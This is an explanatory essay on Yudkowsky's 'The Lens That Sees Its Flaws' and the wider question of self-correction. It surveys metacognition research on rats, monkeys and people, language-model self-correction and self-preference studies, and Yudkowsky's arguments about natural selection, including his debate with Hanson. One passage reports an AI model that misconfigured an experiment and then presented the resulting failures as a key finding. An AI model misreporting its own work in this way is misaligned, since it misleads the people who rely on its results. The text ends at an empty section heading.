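# Yudkowsky's "The Lens That Sees Its Flaws" and the contrast between self-correcting minds and evolution

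## What the 2007 post argues

Eliezer Yudkowsky published the short essay *The Lens That Sees Its Flaws* on the blog Overcoming Bias on 23 September 2007. Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence and decision theory who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. He argues in the essay that the human brain, like any brain, distorts its picture of the world, but that people can learn how it does so and correct for it. He contrasts people throughout with mice, which he thinks cannot correct for their brains' distortions. He does not discuss evolution in the essay, but he contrasted self-correcting minds with natural selection in other posts from 2007 and 2008, where the contrast became part of an argument about self-improving AI.

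The essay was one of several hundred posts Yudkowsky wrote for Overcoming Bias and its offshoot LessWrong between 2006 and 2009, according to MIRI's *Rationality* (2015), and in March 2015 the institute released around 340 of them as an ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. The essay's publication date comes from MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] The Lens That Sees Its Flaws* (2011), part of a LessWrong project that revisited the posts in order. In the ebook, it is the tenth and last essay in "Predictably Wrong", the opening sequence of *Map and Territory*, the first of six books. It follows essays on particular errors, such as the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. The ebook version is titled *The Lens That Sees Its Own Flaws*, and its text is almost the same.

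### From a shoelace to a correction

Yudkowsky starts with the example of an untied shoelace. Sunlight reflects off the lace into the eye, where it strikes the retina. Nerve impulses travel to the visual areas of the brain, which builds a three-dimensional model and recognizes an untied lace in it. The person now has a first-order belief, meaning a belief about the world. The belief is usually true because every link in the chain is ordinary cause and effect. If the lace had been tied, different light would have reached the eye and the person would have believed something else. Yudkowsky calls this dependence entanglement.

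People can investigate every part of that chain. Yudkowsky writes that understanding thought may be somewhat harder than understanding a steam engine, but he does not regard it as a different kind of task. Someone who knows that beliefs come from a process can ask which processes tend to produce true beliefs. This requires distinguishing the map (what the mind represents) from the territory (what is there). In Yudkowsky's description, a mouse's mental world contains cats, holes, cheese and mousetraps but no mouse brains, so a mouse that sees something bizarre cannot suspect its own eyes.

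Yudkowsky treats science as a deliberate pursuit of the same question, describing it as "reflective reasoning about a more reliable process" for making the contents of the mind match the contents of the world. People can examine the rule that scientists should try to falsify theories with repeatable experiments, just as they can examine eyesight. Anyone who thinks about the rule can see that it works because the outcome depends on the world, not on what the theory's author wants. He adds that individuals can use the same kind of reasoning outside the laboratory.

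The last step gives the essay its title. Someone who knows how a process errs can change a belief for that reason alone, which is a second-order correction. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A person who knows the illusion needs no new evidence about the lines to distrust the impression, even though they still look unequal. By contrast, a person who bends down and finds a shoelace tied has new evidence about the lace.

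One reader objected in the comments that animals correct their errors too. People aren't fooled when near objects look bigger than distant ones. The reader, who is nearsighted, could recognize a face from so far away that letters on a sign were blurred. Cells even check DNA for mistakes after copying it. Other readers answered that such mechanisms are fixed, and the objector had already granted that no organism in these examples forms a theory of its own fault. The exchange narrows the claim about mice. Their brains may compensate for many kinds of distortion, but Yudkowsky denies that mice can correct a distortion because they know about it. Several commenters complained that he offers no evidence for this, and only experiments on animals could supply it.

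### Hope and nuclear war

Yudkowsky's example of an error worth correcting comes from the philosophy channel of EFNet, an internet chat network. He asked people there whether they expected a nuclear war within 20 years and, if not, why not. One man expected none for 100 years, because the people who make such decisions were "not interested right now". When Yudkowsky asked why he extended that to 100 years, the man replied, "Pure hope."

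He rejected the idea of nuclear war because it made him unhappy. To show the flaw in this reasoning, Yudkowsky imagines a billion versions of the world, such as the branches in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Nuclear war happens in some of them and not in others. Optimists live in both kinds, and their way of thinking doesn't make them any more likely to be in a peaceful one. A man who notices that he is hopeful therefore learns almost nothing about the risk of war.

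In a footnote, Yudkowsky considers the reply that hope might lower the risk of nuclear war, because a hopeful person works harder, the economy grows, and countries that might have become angry and desperate stay calm. He answers that one person's cheerfulness cannot cut the probability of war by 20%, or by however much it shifted that person's forecast. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows the mismatch. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 30%, and that the person would be hopeful in 50% of the worlds where war comes and in 50.1% of the worlds where it does not. Their hopefulness should then move the estimate from 30% to about 29.96%. If it has moved their estimate to 10%, nearly all of the shift is error.

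Two later commenters tried to save the reply by arguing that the effect could be large if many people shared the hope, or if a general conviction that nuclear war is unreasonable restrained governments. That may well be so, but any forecaster, gloomy or cheerful, can take the same public feeling into account. One of the two conceded that part of the argument gave a reason to hold the belief whether or not it was true.

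### What a correction requires

Once the man in the chatroom sees that his forecast rests on hope, he can stop counting hope as a reason. His remaining reason is the present mood of governments, which supports a forecast for the near future but hardly one for a century. He would need more than this to replace his estimate with a better one.

Suppose a forecaster writes down probabilities for events she would hate to see. She reviews 100 events to which she gave a 10% chance. If her estimates had been accurate, about 10 would have happened, but 30 did. The next time her usual thinking gives 10% for an unwelcome event, she should write 30%. The event still seems just as unlikely to her, and she has learned nothing new about it, but she overrules her impression because she knows how far off such impressions have been.

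She needs to know the direction of the error. *Map and Territory: Summary and Thoughts*, a LessWrong summary of the first book, distinguishes illusions, which may be wrong in no particular direction, from biases, which lean one way, so a person can adjust the other way. If she knows only that her forecasts are unreliable, she has no reason to prefer 30% to 3%.

The size of the error matters as much. One common way to score a forecast is to square its distance from the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that does not as 0. For events that happen 30% of the time, a forecast of *f* has an expected penalty of 0.21 + (*f* − 0.3)². The penalty is 0.25 for her uncorrected 10% and 0.21 for the corrected 30%. If her record alarms her so much that she jumps to 60%, the penalty rises to 0.30, which is worse than if she had kept the biased figure. The same is true of any forecast above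 50%.

She can learn the direction and size of her bias only from a record, and her memory is an unreliable one. The hope that lowers her forecasts may also help her forget bad outcomes or decide that a partial failure didn't count. A list of forecasts, with rules written in advance for what counts as the event happening, makes these errors much less likely. The list also has to be long, because an unbiased forecaster will see three or more of ten 10% events happen about 7% of the time, but her chance of seeing 30 or more in a hundred is below one in a million.

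The past events must also resemble the next one, which makes the method hard to apply to nuclear war, because nobody has a hundred past forecasts of it to check. The man in the chatroom would have to base his correction on forecasts of other things he dreaded, and assume that hope had biased them all to a similar degree.

### Can a flawed lens inspect itself?

A forecaster who keeps a written record doesn't have to judge her optimism by how hopeful she feels. She still has to use her mind to read the outcomes, count them, and infer the next case from the earlier ones. In the comments, a reader named Stuart raised the general difficulty. He asked how people can found reason on their understanding of the world if they understand the world only through reason. "Where is the egg that was not born of a chicken?" Yudkowsky replied that he had been talking only about deliberate rationality. Seeing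 a shoelace already produces beliefs that count as evidence, in mice as well as people, and doesn't require a theory of vision. Reflection, which is using one's mind to examine how well it works, improves a process that was already working.

This reply leaves open why anyone should trust the examination. Philosophers call this problem epistemic circularity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, William Alston argued that nobody can show a basic source of belief, such as perception or memory, to be reliable without relying on that same source at some point. The simplest test of perception is a track-record argument, in which someone collects a sample of perceptual beliefs and sees what proportion are true. But finding out which are true takes more perception. The forecaster's check on herself is also a track-record argument. It involves no obvious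 circle as a test of hope, but it would be circular as a test of eyesight or of inference from the past to the future.

Yudkowsky gave his full answer in July 2008, in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*. He grants that the problem is real. The sun has always risen, but that is a reason to expect it tomorrow only if the future resembles the past, and the past success of that assumption will persuade only people who already accept it. Bayes's theorem does not remove the difficulty, since it needs a prior, a starting assignment of probabilities. If the first nine balls drawn from an urn are three red and six white, someone who thinks the urn-maker picked the chance of red at random between 0 and 1 should give the next ball a 4/11 chance of being red. Someone who thinks the urn began with ten balls of each color should say 7/11, because seven red and four white remain. Yudkowsky also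 imagines minds with backward priors, which expect a thing less the more often it has happened, and which would therefore treat their rule's constant failure as a reason to keep using it.

Yudkowsky does not claim to refute such minds from neutral ground, because he thinks there is none. People can only deal with their doubts using the minds they have. He objects to declaring any assumption off limits. He thinks people should keep examining their principles with their full present intelligence, even though that intelligence depends on those principles. If a principle seems wrong, they should change it and examine their principles again.

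To show that this does not justify all circular reasoning, Yudkowsky describes a sheet of paper that says everything on the sheet is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The sheet supports itself, but nothing connects it to any helium atom, so it could be right only by a miraculous coincidence. If believing the sheet were a way to learn the mass of helium, a person could map the universe from a living room with the blinds drawn.

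Yudkowsky can give a causal account of why brains work. Natural selection would quickly have eliminated creatures whose expectations ran backward, which gives some reason to trust the survivors' brains. The same account also gives reasons for doubt, since selection on the ancestral savanna did not favor mathematical ability. In this later essay, Yudkowsky uses evolution as evidence about how far to trust a brain and does not present it as a process that fails to correct itself.

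Yudkowsky relies on common sense to separate reflection from circular reasoning, and admits that a determined believer will call the scrap of paper a "reflective loop". Titelbaum (2010), in *Tell Me You Love Me*, draws the distinction more sharply. His example is Roxanne, a character invented by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, who has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge works. Day after day she reads the gauge, believes it, notes that gauge and tank agree, and eventually concludes that the gauge is reliable. Titelbaum calls such a procedure a "no-lose investigation", one that can justify a claim but could never have undermined it.

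The sheet of paper has the same defect, but the forecaster's record does not, because it could have shown 10 events or 30. Yudkowsky nearly applies this test when he considers people who believe the Bible on its own authority. He writes that if it had contained the periodic table centuries before chemistry, its statement about its own origin would deserve to be taken seriously. A book can fail when people check it against other facts. Trust in the brain can fail too, and it partly has, because psychologists used human brains to discover human biases.

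The minds with backward priors are harder to deal with. Their rule has always failed, and they take each failure as a reason to expect success. If it had always succeeded, they would have expected it to fail. Their investigation could therefore have gone against them, so they pass Titelbaum's test, which Roxanne fails. Yudkowsky's remaining argument, from natural selection, assumes that the past is a guide, which these minds refuse to accept. His answer thus rules out self-certification but gives no neutral reason to prefer ordinary induction to its reverse. He expects no such reason, and remarks that there is "no argument that you can explain to a rock".

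Philosophers disagree about how troubling this is. In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, Barnett (2013) defends, with qualifications, the view that consulting a doubtful source about its own reliability is no worse than consulting it about anything else. A dubious witness may be unable to vouch for his own honesty simply because he is no good as a witness on any subject. This view fits Yudkowsky's proposal to treat "Should I trust my brain?" as a question like any other. By contrast, *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* concludes that Alston's view that circular arguments can justify their conclusions has more serious drawbacks than even he thought.

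This dispute matters very little to the forecaster. Hope distorts her estimates, and she detects the distortion by reading and counting, which hope affects much less. The method works only because the fault is mostly confined to her estimates. One commenter remarked that the lens may see only part of itself, and may miss some flaws even in that part. If the same error affected her estimates, her reading and her counting, the record might not show it.

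## Whether animals, people and language models can correct their own errors

Yudkowsky claims in *The Lens That Sees Its Flaws*, without citing evidence, that mice "can't think about thinking" and that the ability to correct for its own biases makes a mind "far more powerful". Psychologists have tested versions of both claims on animals and people, and AI researchers now run similar tests on language models.

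### Animals

Psychologists call thinking about one's own thinking metacognition, and divide it into monitoring and control. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of an arctic fox, illustrates the division with students revising for an exam, who monitor their learning when they judge how much they have learned and control it when they use that judgment to decide when to stop. In recent decades, researchers have reported evidence of metacognition, which they once thought unique to humans, in dolphins, rats, rhesus macaques, chimpanzees, orangutans and scrub jays.

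The best-known experiment on rats appears in Foote and Crystal's *Metacognition in the Rat* (2007). Rats heard a burst of noise lasting 2 to 8 seconds and had to classify it as short or long. Bursts near the dividing line of about 4 seconds were hard to classify. A correct answer earned six food pellets and a wrong one earned nothing. On some trials the rat could decline the test and collect a guaranteed three pellets, while on others it had to answer. The rats declined most often when the burst was close to 4 seconds. On these difficult bursts they also made more mistakes when they had to take the test than when they chose to. Foote and Crystal concluded that rats know when they do not know the answer.

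Smith, Beran and colleagues (2008), in *The Comparative Study of Metacognition*, used a simulation to show that simple reward learning could produce both results. The rat has nearly always been rewarded for answering "short" after a 2-second burst, so it has a strong habit of giving that answer. That habit weakens as bursts get longer, and the habit of answering "long" weakens as they get shorter. Declining always earns three pellets, so the tendency to decline is equally strong at every burst length. Near 4 seconds, that tendency is stronger than either habit, so the rat declines.

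The difference in accuracy follows from errors in the rat's sense of time. A burst of 4.4 seconds may seem like 4.1 seconds on one trial and 5 on another. The rat declines the test when the burst seems like 4.1 and correctly answers "long" when it seems like 5. It therefore tends to take the tests on which its error happens to favor the right answer, without ever having to represent its own uncertainty.

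Foote and Crystal responded to the objection with another experiment, published in 2012 as *Play It Again*, in which the rats could choose to hear the burst a second time before classifying it. One part of the data fitted metacognition better than simple learning, but other parts did not fit metacognition at all. They wrote that the results cast doubt on earlier findings of metacognition in rats.

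Other experimenters have tried to rule out simple learning by asking animals to judge a memory. *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, a 2020 review, describes a test in which rhesus macaques saw an image and later chose whether to take a memory test on it. They did better on tests they had chosen than on tests they could not refuse. The image was no longer in view when they chose, so they were not reacting to how difficult it looked. But a faint memory might still make a monkey refuse the test without the monkey thinking about its memory, and the philosopher Peter Carruthers has defended explanations of this kind.

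Animals can also look for information they lack. In the 2023 study *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information*, rats looked behind them far more often in a memory task that required information from there than in a task that did not, although they did so less as the trials went on. In a pilot study from the same year, *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking*, none of the four rats sought information in advance. According to the paper, four rats are too few for a firm conclusion, and early tests on pigeons also failed before later designs succeeded. The dispute remains open, and the evidence is better for monkeys than for rats.

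If rats do sense their own uncertainty, Yudkowsky's remark about thinking is too strong, but his claim about correction could still be true. A rat that declines a test knows at most that it is likely to get this one wrong, not in which direction it would err. To make a second-order correction, it would have to know something like "I tend to hear long bursts as shorter than they are", and then answer "long" when a burst seemed slightly too short to be a long one.

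*Information-seeking in mice (Mus musculus) during visual discrimination* (Hataji and Goto, 2024) studies the animal Yudkowsky uses as his example, and it opens with a human case that shows the difference. A person who has forgotten a password can keep trying to recall it, or she can recognize that passwords are hard to remember and get a password manager. In getting the manager, she acts on a general belief about her memory before it fails again.

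To look for such a belief, an experimenter could find rats that consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate durations, let them discover this in one task, and see whether they adjust in a new task before any reward teaches them to. If they did adjust, their sense of time might only have recalibrated. None of the experiments above ran a test like this, so they don't refute Yudkowsky's claim about correction, and they largely don't test it.

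### People

People can have theories about their own errors, and psychology textbooks describe many of them. It is less clear how much these theories help. *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* (Wilson and Brekke, 1994) sets out what a person needs in order to remove an unwanted influence from a judgment. She must be aware of the influence, want to correct for it, know the direction and size of the error, and have enough control over her response to adjust it. Wilson and Brekke doubted that people often meet all these conditions.

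Many people do not notice their own biases because they think only others are affected. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) described eight biases to Stanford students, who rated themselves as less susceptible than the average American. In another experiment, students compared themselves with their peers on various personal qualities, then read that people tend to rate themselves too favorably in such comparisons. Even after reading this, only 24% said their own ratings had been too generous, while 63% called them accurate and 13% thought they had been too modest.

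In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that neither cognitive ability nor a reflective style of thinking reduced the blind spot for classic reasoning errors such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward itself. If anything, the more able participants had a larger blind spot. People with no blind spot were also no better at avoiding the biases. Someone can admit to being as biased as everyone else without knowing how large their errors are or being in the habit of checking for them.

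*Valuing Thoughts, Ignoring Behavior* (Pronin and Kugler, 2007) traced the blind spot to introspection. People judge whether others are biased by looking at their behavior, but judge themselves by looking inward for a biased motive. They rarely find one, because most biases work outside awareness. Participants who first read an article about how little introspection reveals about the mind no longer rated themselves as less biased than other people.

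*Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, which Yudkowsky published five months before the essay on the lens, warns that knowledge of bias can do harm. He recalls telling his mother that experts who claim 99% confidence are right only about 70% of the time. He hurriedly added that she should apply this evenhandedly, including to herself, but she replied that it was great and that she would use it all the time. A person who knows a long list of biases can always find one in an argument she dislikes. Yudkowsky cites research by Taber and Lodge in which politically knowledgeable people were more prone to biased reasoning because they knew more that they could use against unwelcome evidence. His warning adds a condition to the later essay, because someone who corrects only the conclusions she dislikes will end up further from the truth than someone who has never heard of bias.

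Some training reduces bias. Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, had participants either watch an explanatory video or play a computer game that gave them practice and personal feedback on their errors. Across two experiments, the training covered six biases, including anchoring and the bias blind spot. The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced it by about 19% at both points. The games' larger effect suggests that people benefit from seeing their own mistakes as well as from learning that a bias exists.

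People who score as less biased after training may only have learned to recognize tests of bias. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) therefore disguised the test as a business case, modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The 290 graduate students played the game either before or after the case, and did not know the two were related. Those who had already played were 29% less likely to choose the biased solution. The course timetable determined who trained first, so the assignment was close to random, but the study covers only one bias and one decision.

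Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, found only 12 studies that adequately tested whether the effects of training people to avoid cognitive biases last at least two weeks, and only one that tested whether they transfer to a different setting. The effects usually lasted, and games worked better than videos. The reviewers still judged that there was too little evidence to show that the training substantially improves real-life decisions.

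The best measure of practical benefit comes from forecasting, which is also Yudkowsky's example. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) studied a four-year series of tournaments in which volunteers gave probabilities for world events. Some of them took less than an hour of training in probability and common biases. Their forecasts scored 6% to 11% better than those of untrained forecasters, measured by squared distance from the outcomes. That is a good result for so little training, but much less than "far more powerful" suggests. Part of the gain must also come from techniques that don't require forecasters to know their own biases, such as looking up how often similar events have happened.

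### Language models

Experimenters can plant an error in a language model's own answer, so they know exactly what the error is. Tsui (2025) did this with 14 open models in *Self-Correction Bench*. In one condition, the model had to continue its own reply, which already contained a mistake such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the same mistake appeared in the user's message.

Tsui defined the blind spot as 1 − *a*/*b*, where *a* is how often the model reaches the correct final answer when the error is in its own reply, and *b* is how often it does so when the error comes from the user. A model that recovers from 80% of users' errors and 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average across the models was 64.5%, so they often left mistakes in their own text that they knew how to fix. This pattern resembles the human blind spot but has a different cause.

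Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. One model, Qwen3-14B, improved from 11.7% to 86.8% accuracy. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In several common collections of example answers, the typical answer contains no words that mark a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the typical answer contains 30 or more. Training a small model on 5,306 such examples cut its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and today's leading models are reasoning models, so developers have since largely trained away the fault measured at 64.5%.

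The planted errors also make self-correction look easier than it is. Tsui collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models as someone else's work. The models caught only between 4.3% and 10.8%. Catching these errors shows that the models could have fixed them, but many of the others may have been beyond their ability. "Wait" also prompts a model to check its work again without telling it how it tends to err, which falls short of a second-order correction.

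Mistakes in a whole piece of work are harder to spot than a wrong sum. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from daily work at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a mistake from an earlier round. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Yudkowsky attributes the same error to mice, which mistake a fault in their own eyes for a fact about the world.

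Some models, when they act as judges, rate their own answers higher than those of other models. This preference may come from poor judging rather than favoritism. Someone who believes that 7 times 8 is 54 will mark 54 as correct on her own paper and on everyone else's. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses models of matched ability to estimate how much of the preference comes from poor judging. With this control, measured self-preference on a set of mathematics problems fell by almost 99% on average. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, 7 of 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

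The bias doesn't always favor the judge. Of 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight favored their own output, nine were biased against it and three were close to neutral. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues found no reduction in self-preference among more capable models, much as West, Meserve and Stanovich found for more capable people. A model's judgment of its own output is a poor guide to when it should revise, whether the bias comes from favoritism or from poor judging.

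### Looking inward

A model might correct its errors better if it could observe its own workings. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether a model could detect a "thought" planted in it. Lindsey recorded the model's internal activity in response to a request about a particular word and subtracted its average activity for other words. The difference served as the model's representation of that word. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts, added the representation to its activity on some trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

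To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before writing the word for it, and name the thought correctly. If it had written the word first, it could have inferred the answer from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20% of trials under the most favorable settings. In 100 trials without an injection, production versions of the Claude models never reported one.

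Other researchers have repeated the result in open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports substantial detection across 821 concepts with no false alarms, though the models only sometimes named the right concept. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a model that handles images and text detected 45% of 150 injected concepts and named 35%, with three false alarms in 972 trials. The ability is fragile, and in *Latent Introspection* (2026), providing a document about introspection helped a Qwen model but cut a Llama model's accuracy from 75% to 38%.

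In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object that a model that says "yes" whenever its state is unusual would pass Lindsey's test without observing its own thoughts. Smith, Beran and colleagues raised the same objection about rats. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they used only the prompt to push the model toward a concept, without injecting it into the model's internal activity. Four open models often reported these as injections, even after being instructed to tell prompting and injection apart. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models, so it does not settle what those models do. They make the comparison with animal research themselves, and argue that behavior will not settle the question without evidence about the mechanism.

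Even perfect detection of injected thoughts would not show that a model can notice its own biases, which is the hardest part of the self-correction Yudkowsky describes. An injected thought departs from the model's normal state, but a bias is part of that state, so a model that always overrates its own work has nothing unusual to notice when it does so again. Similarly, the man in the chatroom could report that he felt hope, but no amount of attention to the feeling would have told him how much it had changed his forecast.

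### Outside checks

Medical trials let us directly compare knowing about a bias with removing its cause. *Observer Bias in Randomised Clinical Trials with Binary Outcomes* (Hróbjartsson et al., 2012) collected 21 trials in which some assessors knew which patients had received the treatment and others, judging the same outcome, did not. Those who knew exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average. Medical researchers have understood this bias for generations, yet hiding the information from assessors worked better than asking them to allow for it.

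This fits Yudkowsky's account of science much better than it fits a picture in which a person notices a bias and adjusts her belief in her head. Someone had to understand that expectations distort observation before anyone could think of blinding the assessors, and no mouse will ever understand that. Self-knowledge helps most when people use it to design a procedure, because the procedure then works even for assessors who are sure they don't need it.

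However, the check has to be independent of the fault. Tsui suggests passing one model's output to another as if it came from a user. This would help with errors that models overlook only in their own replies, but much less with errors that both models share. If both models give 7 times 8 as 54, the second won't flag the first one's mistake, and finding it will require a calculator or a person who knows the answer.

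## Why natural selection does not redesign itself

When medical researchers keep assessors from knowing which treatment each patient received, they are changing a procedure because they know how it goes wrong. Between November 2007 and November 2008, in posts other than "The Lens That Sees Its Flaws," Yudkowsky argued that natural selection works slowly and has almost never changed its own procedure.

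### How slow selection is

In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, posted on 3 November 2007, Yudkowsky calculated how slowly a beneficial mutation spreads. Suppose a mutation gives its carriers 1 + *s* times as many children as everyone else in a population of *N*. If it spreads at all, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to reach every member, where ln is the natural logarithm. A mutation worth 3% (*s* = 0.03) in a population of 100,000 takes 768 generations, or about 19,000 years in a species with 25-year generations. The formula follows from compound growth. In this example, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers rises by about 3% a generation and has to climb from roughly 1:100,000 to 100,000:1. A larger population makes little difference. With 500,000 members, the spread takes 875 generations.

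Most beneficial mutations disappear early on, because at first a single animal carries the mutation and may die young or pass on no copy. If the number of copies passed on varies at random around an average of 1.03, the mutation vanishes in the first generation about 36% of the time. The chance that it spreads through the whole population is about 2*s*, which is 6% here, whatever the population's size. The mutation can arise again, but Yudkowsky estimates that this could take 100 generations in a population of a million, with one copying error per 100 million DNA letters. With a 6% chance each time, it would take an average of about 17 attempts, or 1,700 generations, for one to succeed.

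Adaptations with several parts take even longer to evolve. Yudkowsky imagines a gene B that gives a 5% fitness advantage, but only to animals that also carry gene A. While 1% of animals have A, B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of spreading through the population is 0.1%. Once they all have A, B's chance is 10%. The parts therefore mostly evolve one after another, and each has to be useful when it appears. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, because she can make a part that won't be useful until she adds another. She can also change several parts together, learn from a single failed test and copy other people's work, whereas a new venom that evolves in snakes doesn't spread to foxes.

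The formulas give the time a single useful gene takes to spread, but in a sexual species many can spread at once. Bacteria can even acquire useful genes from other species. Both processes make selection faster than one would expect from the 768-generation figure, but they don't give it the programmer's foresight.

In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, posted the next day, Yudkowsky tried to calculate how much information selection can protect from copying errors. He assumed that each death removes one harmful mutation and that selection eliminates about half of each generation of mammals. He concluded that at most 100 million letters of the human genome, or 25 megabytes, could be meaningful. His own simulation didn't match this limit, and he added a note telling readers not to cite the calculation.

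A later summary that Yudkowsky co-wrote explains the flaw. The animals that die tend to carry more harmful mutations than average, so one death can remove several. In simulations where animals mixed their genes by mating, the amount of information selection could maintain scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate, so a tenfold cut in copying errors would allow a hundred times as much. The two formulas for the spread of a gene are standard population genetics and don't depend on the failed bound.

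### The protected level

Yudkowsky counts sexual mixing as one of the few improvements to selection itself. He explains this in *Optimization and the Singularity* (June 2008), now titled *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. He wrote it during a debate with Robin Hanson, an economist on the same blog, who used past changes in growth rates to estimate future ones.

Yudkowsky treats natural selection and human design as two kinds of optimization process, meaning anything that reliably hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. Assembling car parts at random would almost never produce a working car, but engineers reliably build them. Natural selection has produced cats and butterflies, which are just as improbable.

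Yudkowsky places cats and butterflies on the object level, and the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection that produced them on the meta level. A new adaptation can make others possible, so evolution may speed up while the cycle stays the same. He compares the cycle to an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Those programs change, but they do not rewrite the interpreter running in the background. He calls this a protected meta level.

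Yudkowsky allows three exceptions. Sex added recombination and mating to the cycle. DNA separated information storage from the cell's chemical work and made copying more accurate. Cells tied a set of genes to a common fate, so genes that cooperated shared the benefits. In a later post, he concedes that whether cells count is "a matter of taste", and that his abstractions begin to break down when he applies them to DNA. This weakens the argument, because changes to the meta level are rare only under a strict definition. If every change that opens up many new possibilities counts, there have been far more than three.

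People have foresight and natural selection does not, but Yudkowsky argues that both have a protected meta level, meaning that neither redesigns the process by which it optimizes. People have invented writing, mathematics and science, but with the same prefrontal cortex, temporal cortex and cerebellum as the first farmers. The first person to work out Bayes's theorem did not start to think according to it, and no self-help book can turn an ordinary reader into Einstein. The forecaster who changes her 10% to 30% has corrected a belief, but her brain will probably suggest 10% again next time. Yudkowsky expected that only a machine able to rewrite all of its own optimizing would lack a protected meta level.

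### Why improvements to selection are rare

In *Life's Story Continues* (November 2008), Yudkowsky explains why natural selection so seldom improves itself. He writes that faster evolution is "just not a valid reason for something to evolve", because a gene spreads through the children of its carriers, and speeding up evolution a thousand generations from now does not increase the number of carriers today. Any such gene must also benefit its carriers within about two generations, he writes, or it will go extinct.

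This is why sex puzzles biologists. A mother who mates passes on only half her genes to each child, while one who clones herself passes on all of them, so sex needs a benefit that arrives quickly enough to outweigh this disadvantage. One candidate is protection against parasites, which adapt to the parents and have more difficulty infecting children who differ from them. A commenter cited this example to argue that long-term benefits are often "short term benefits writ large", and that selection therefore does favor faster evolution. Yudkowsky found the parasite explanation plausible. It satisfies his condition, but it also makes the condition less restrictive, because improvements to selection will be common wherever short-term and long-term benefits coincide.

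### Hanson's test against history

In *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism* (2008), Hanson had already answered the June essay. He read it as implying that new optimization processes, such as natural selection or human culture, should have increased growth the most. Changes to those processes, such as cells, sex, writing and science, should have had the next largest effect, and all other innovations should have mattered much less.

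He compared this ranking with five major events in the fossil record: the first cells (3.8 billion years ago), filamentous bacteria (3.5 billion), single-celled organisms with nuclei (1.8 billion), ones that reproduced sexually (1.1 billion) and multicellular animals (0.6 billion). By his count, perhaps two of these were changes to selection itself, and none was a new optimization process. He granted that the fossil record is too poor for a strong test.

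Hanson found better data in human history. Humans, farming and industry each raised the growth rate by a similar factor when they arrived, although the ranking implies that the arrival of humans should have raised it by far the most. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write and what they wrote did little for farmers. Hanson thought farming became possible once people had gradually learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without causing an industrial revolution. He guessed that industry depended on networks of specialists, which only a large and dense economy could support. He also doubted that a machine able to change its own meta level would be wise enough to change it usefully.

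Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had read too much into the essay, and that he had not considered farming at all when writing it. He saw farming as an object-level invention that affected the meta level indirectly. It fed perhaps a hundred times as many people, and its surpluses supported cities, where specialists invented writing. In *Observing Optimization* (November 2008), he objected to using growth as the measure. Wolves that spend 10% more energy to hunt 20% better may replace the old wolves and leave a smaller population, because the supply of rabbits is limited. He would instead measure how fast a new adaptation replaces an old one. He also denied that meta-level changes always matter most, since an object-level invention can have enormous effects by making other inventions possible.

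Hanson asked why anyone should expect a future meta-level change to cause a speedup if past speedups had other causes. Yudkowsky answered that he wanted only a rough prediction, which could fit the data much less closely than a forecast of growth rates. Hanson's argument is stronger here. Yudkowsky gives good reasons why a change to selection might not show up as growth, but for the same reasons he cannot use the history of growth as evidence for his theory. Hanson eventually accepted that meta-level innovations may be larger on average than others, but insisted that many other things matter too.

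### Evidence from bacteria

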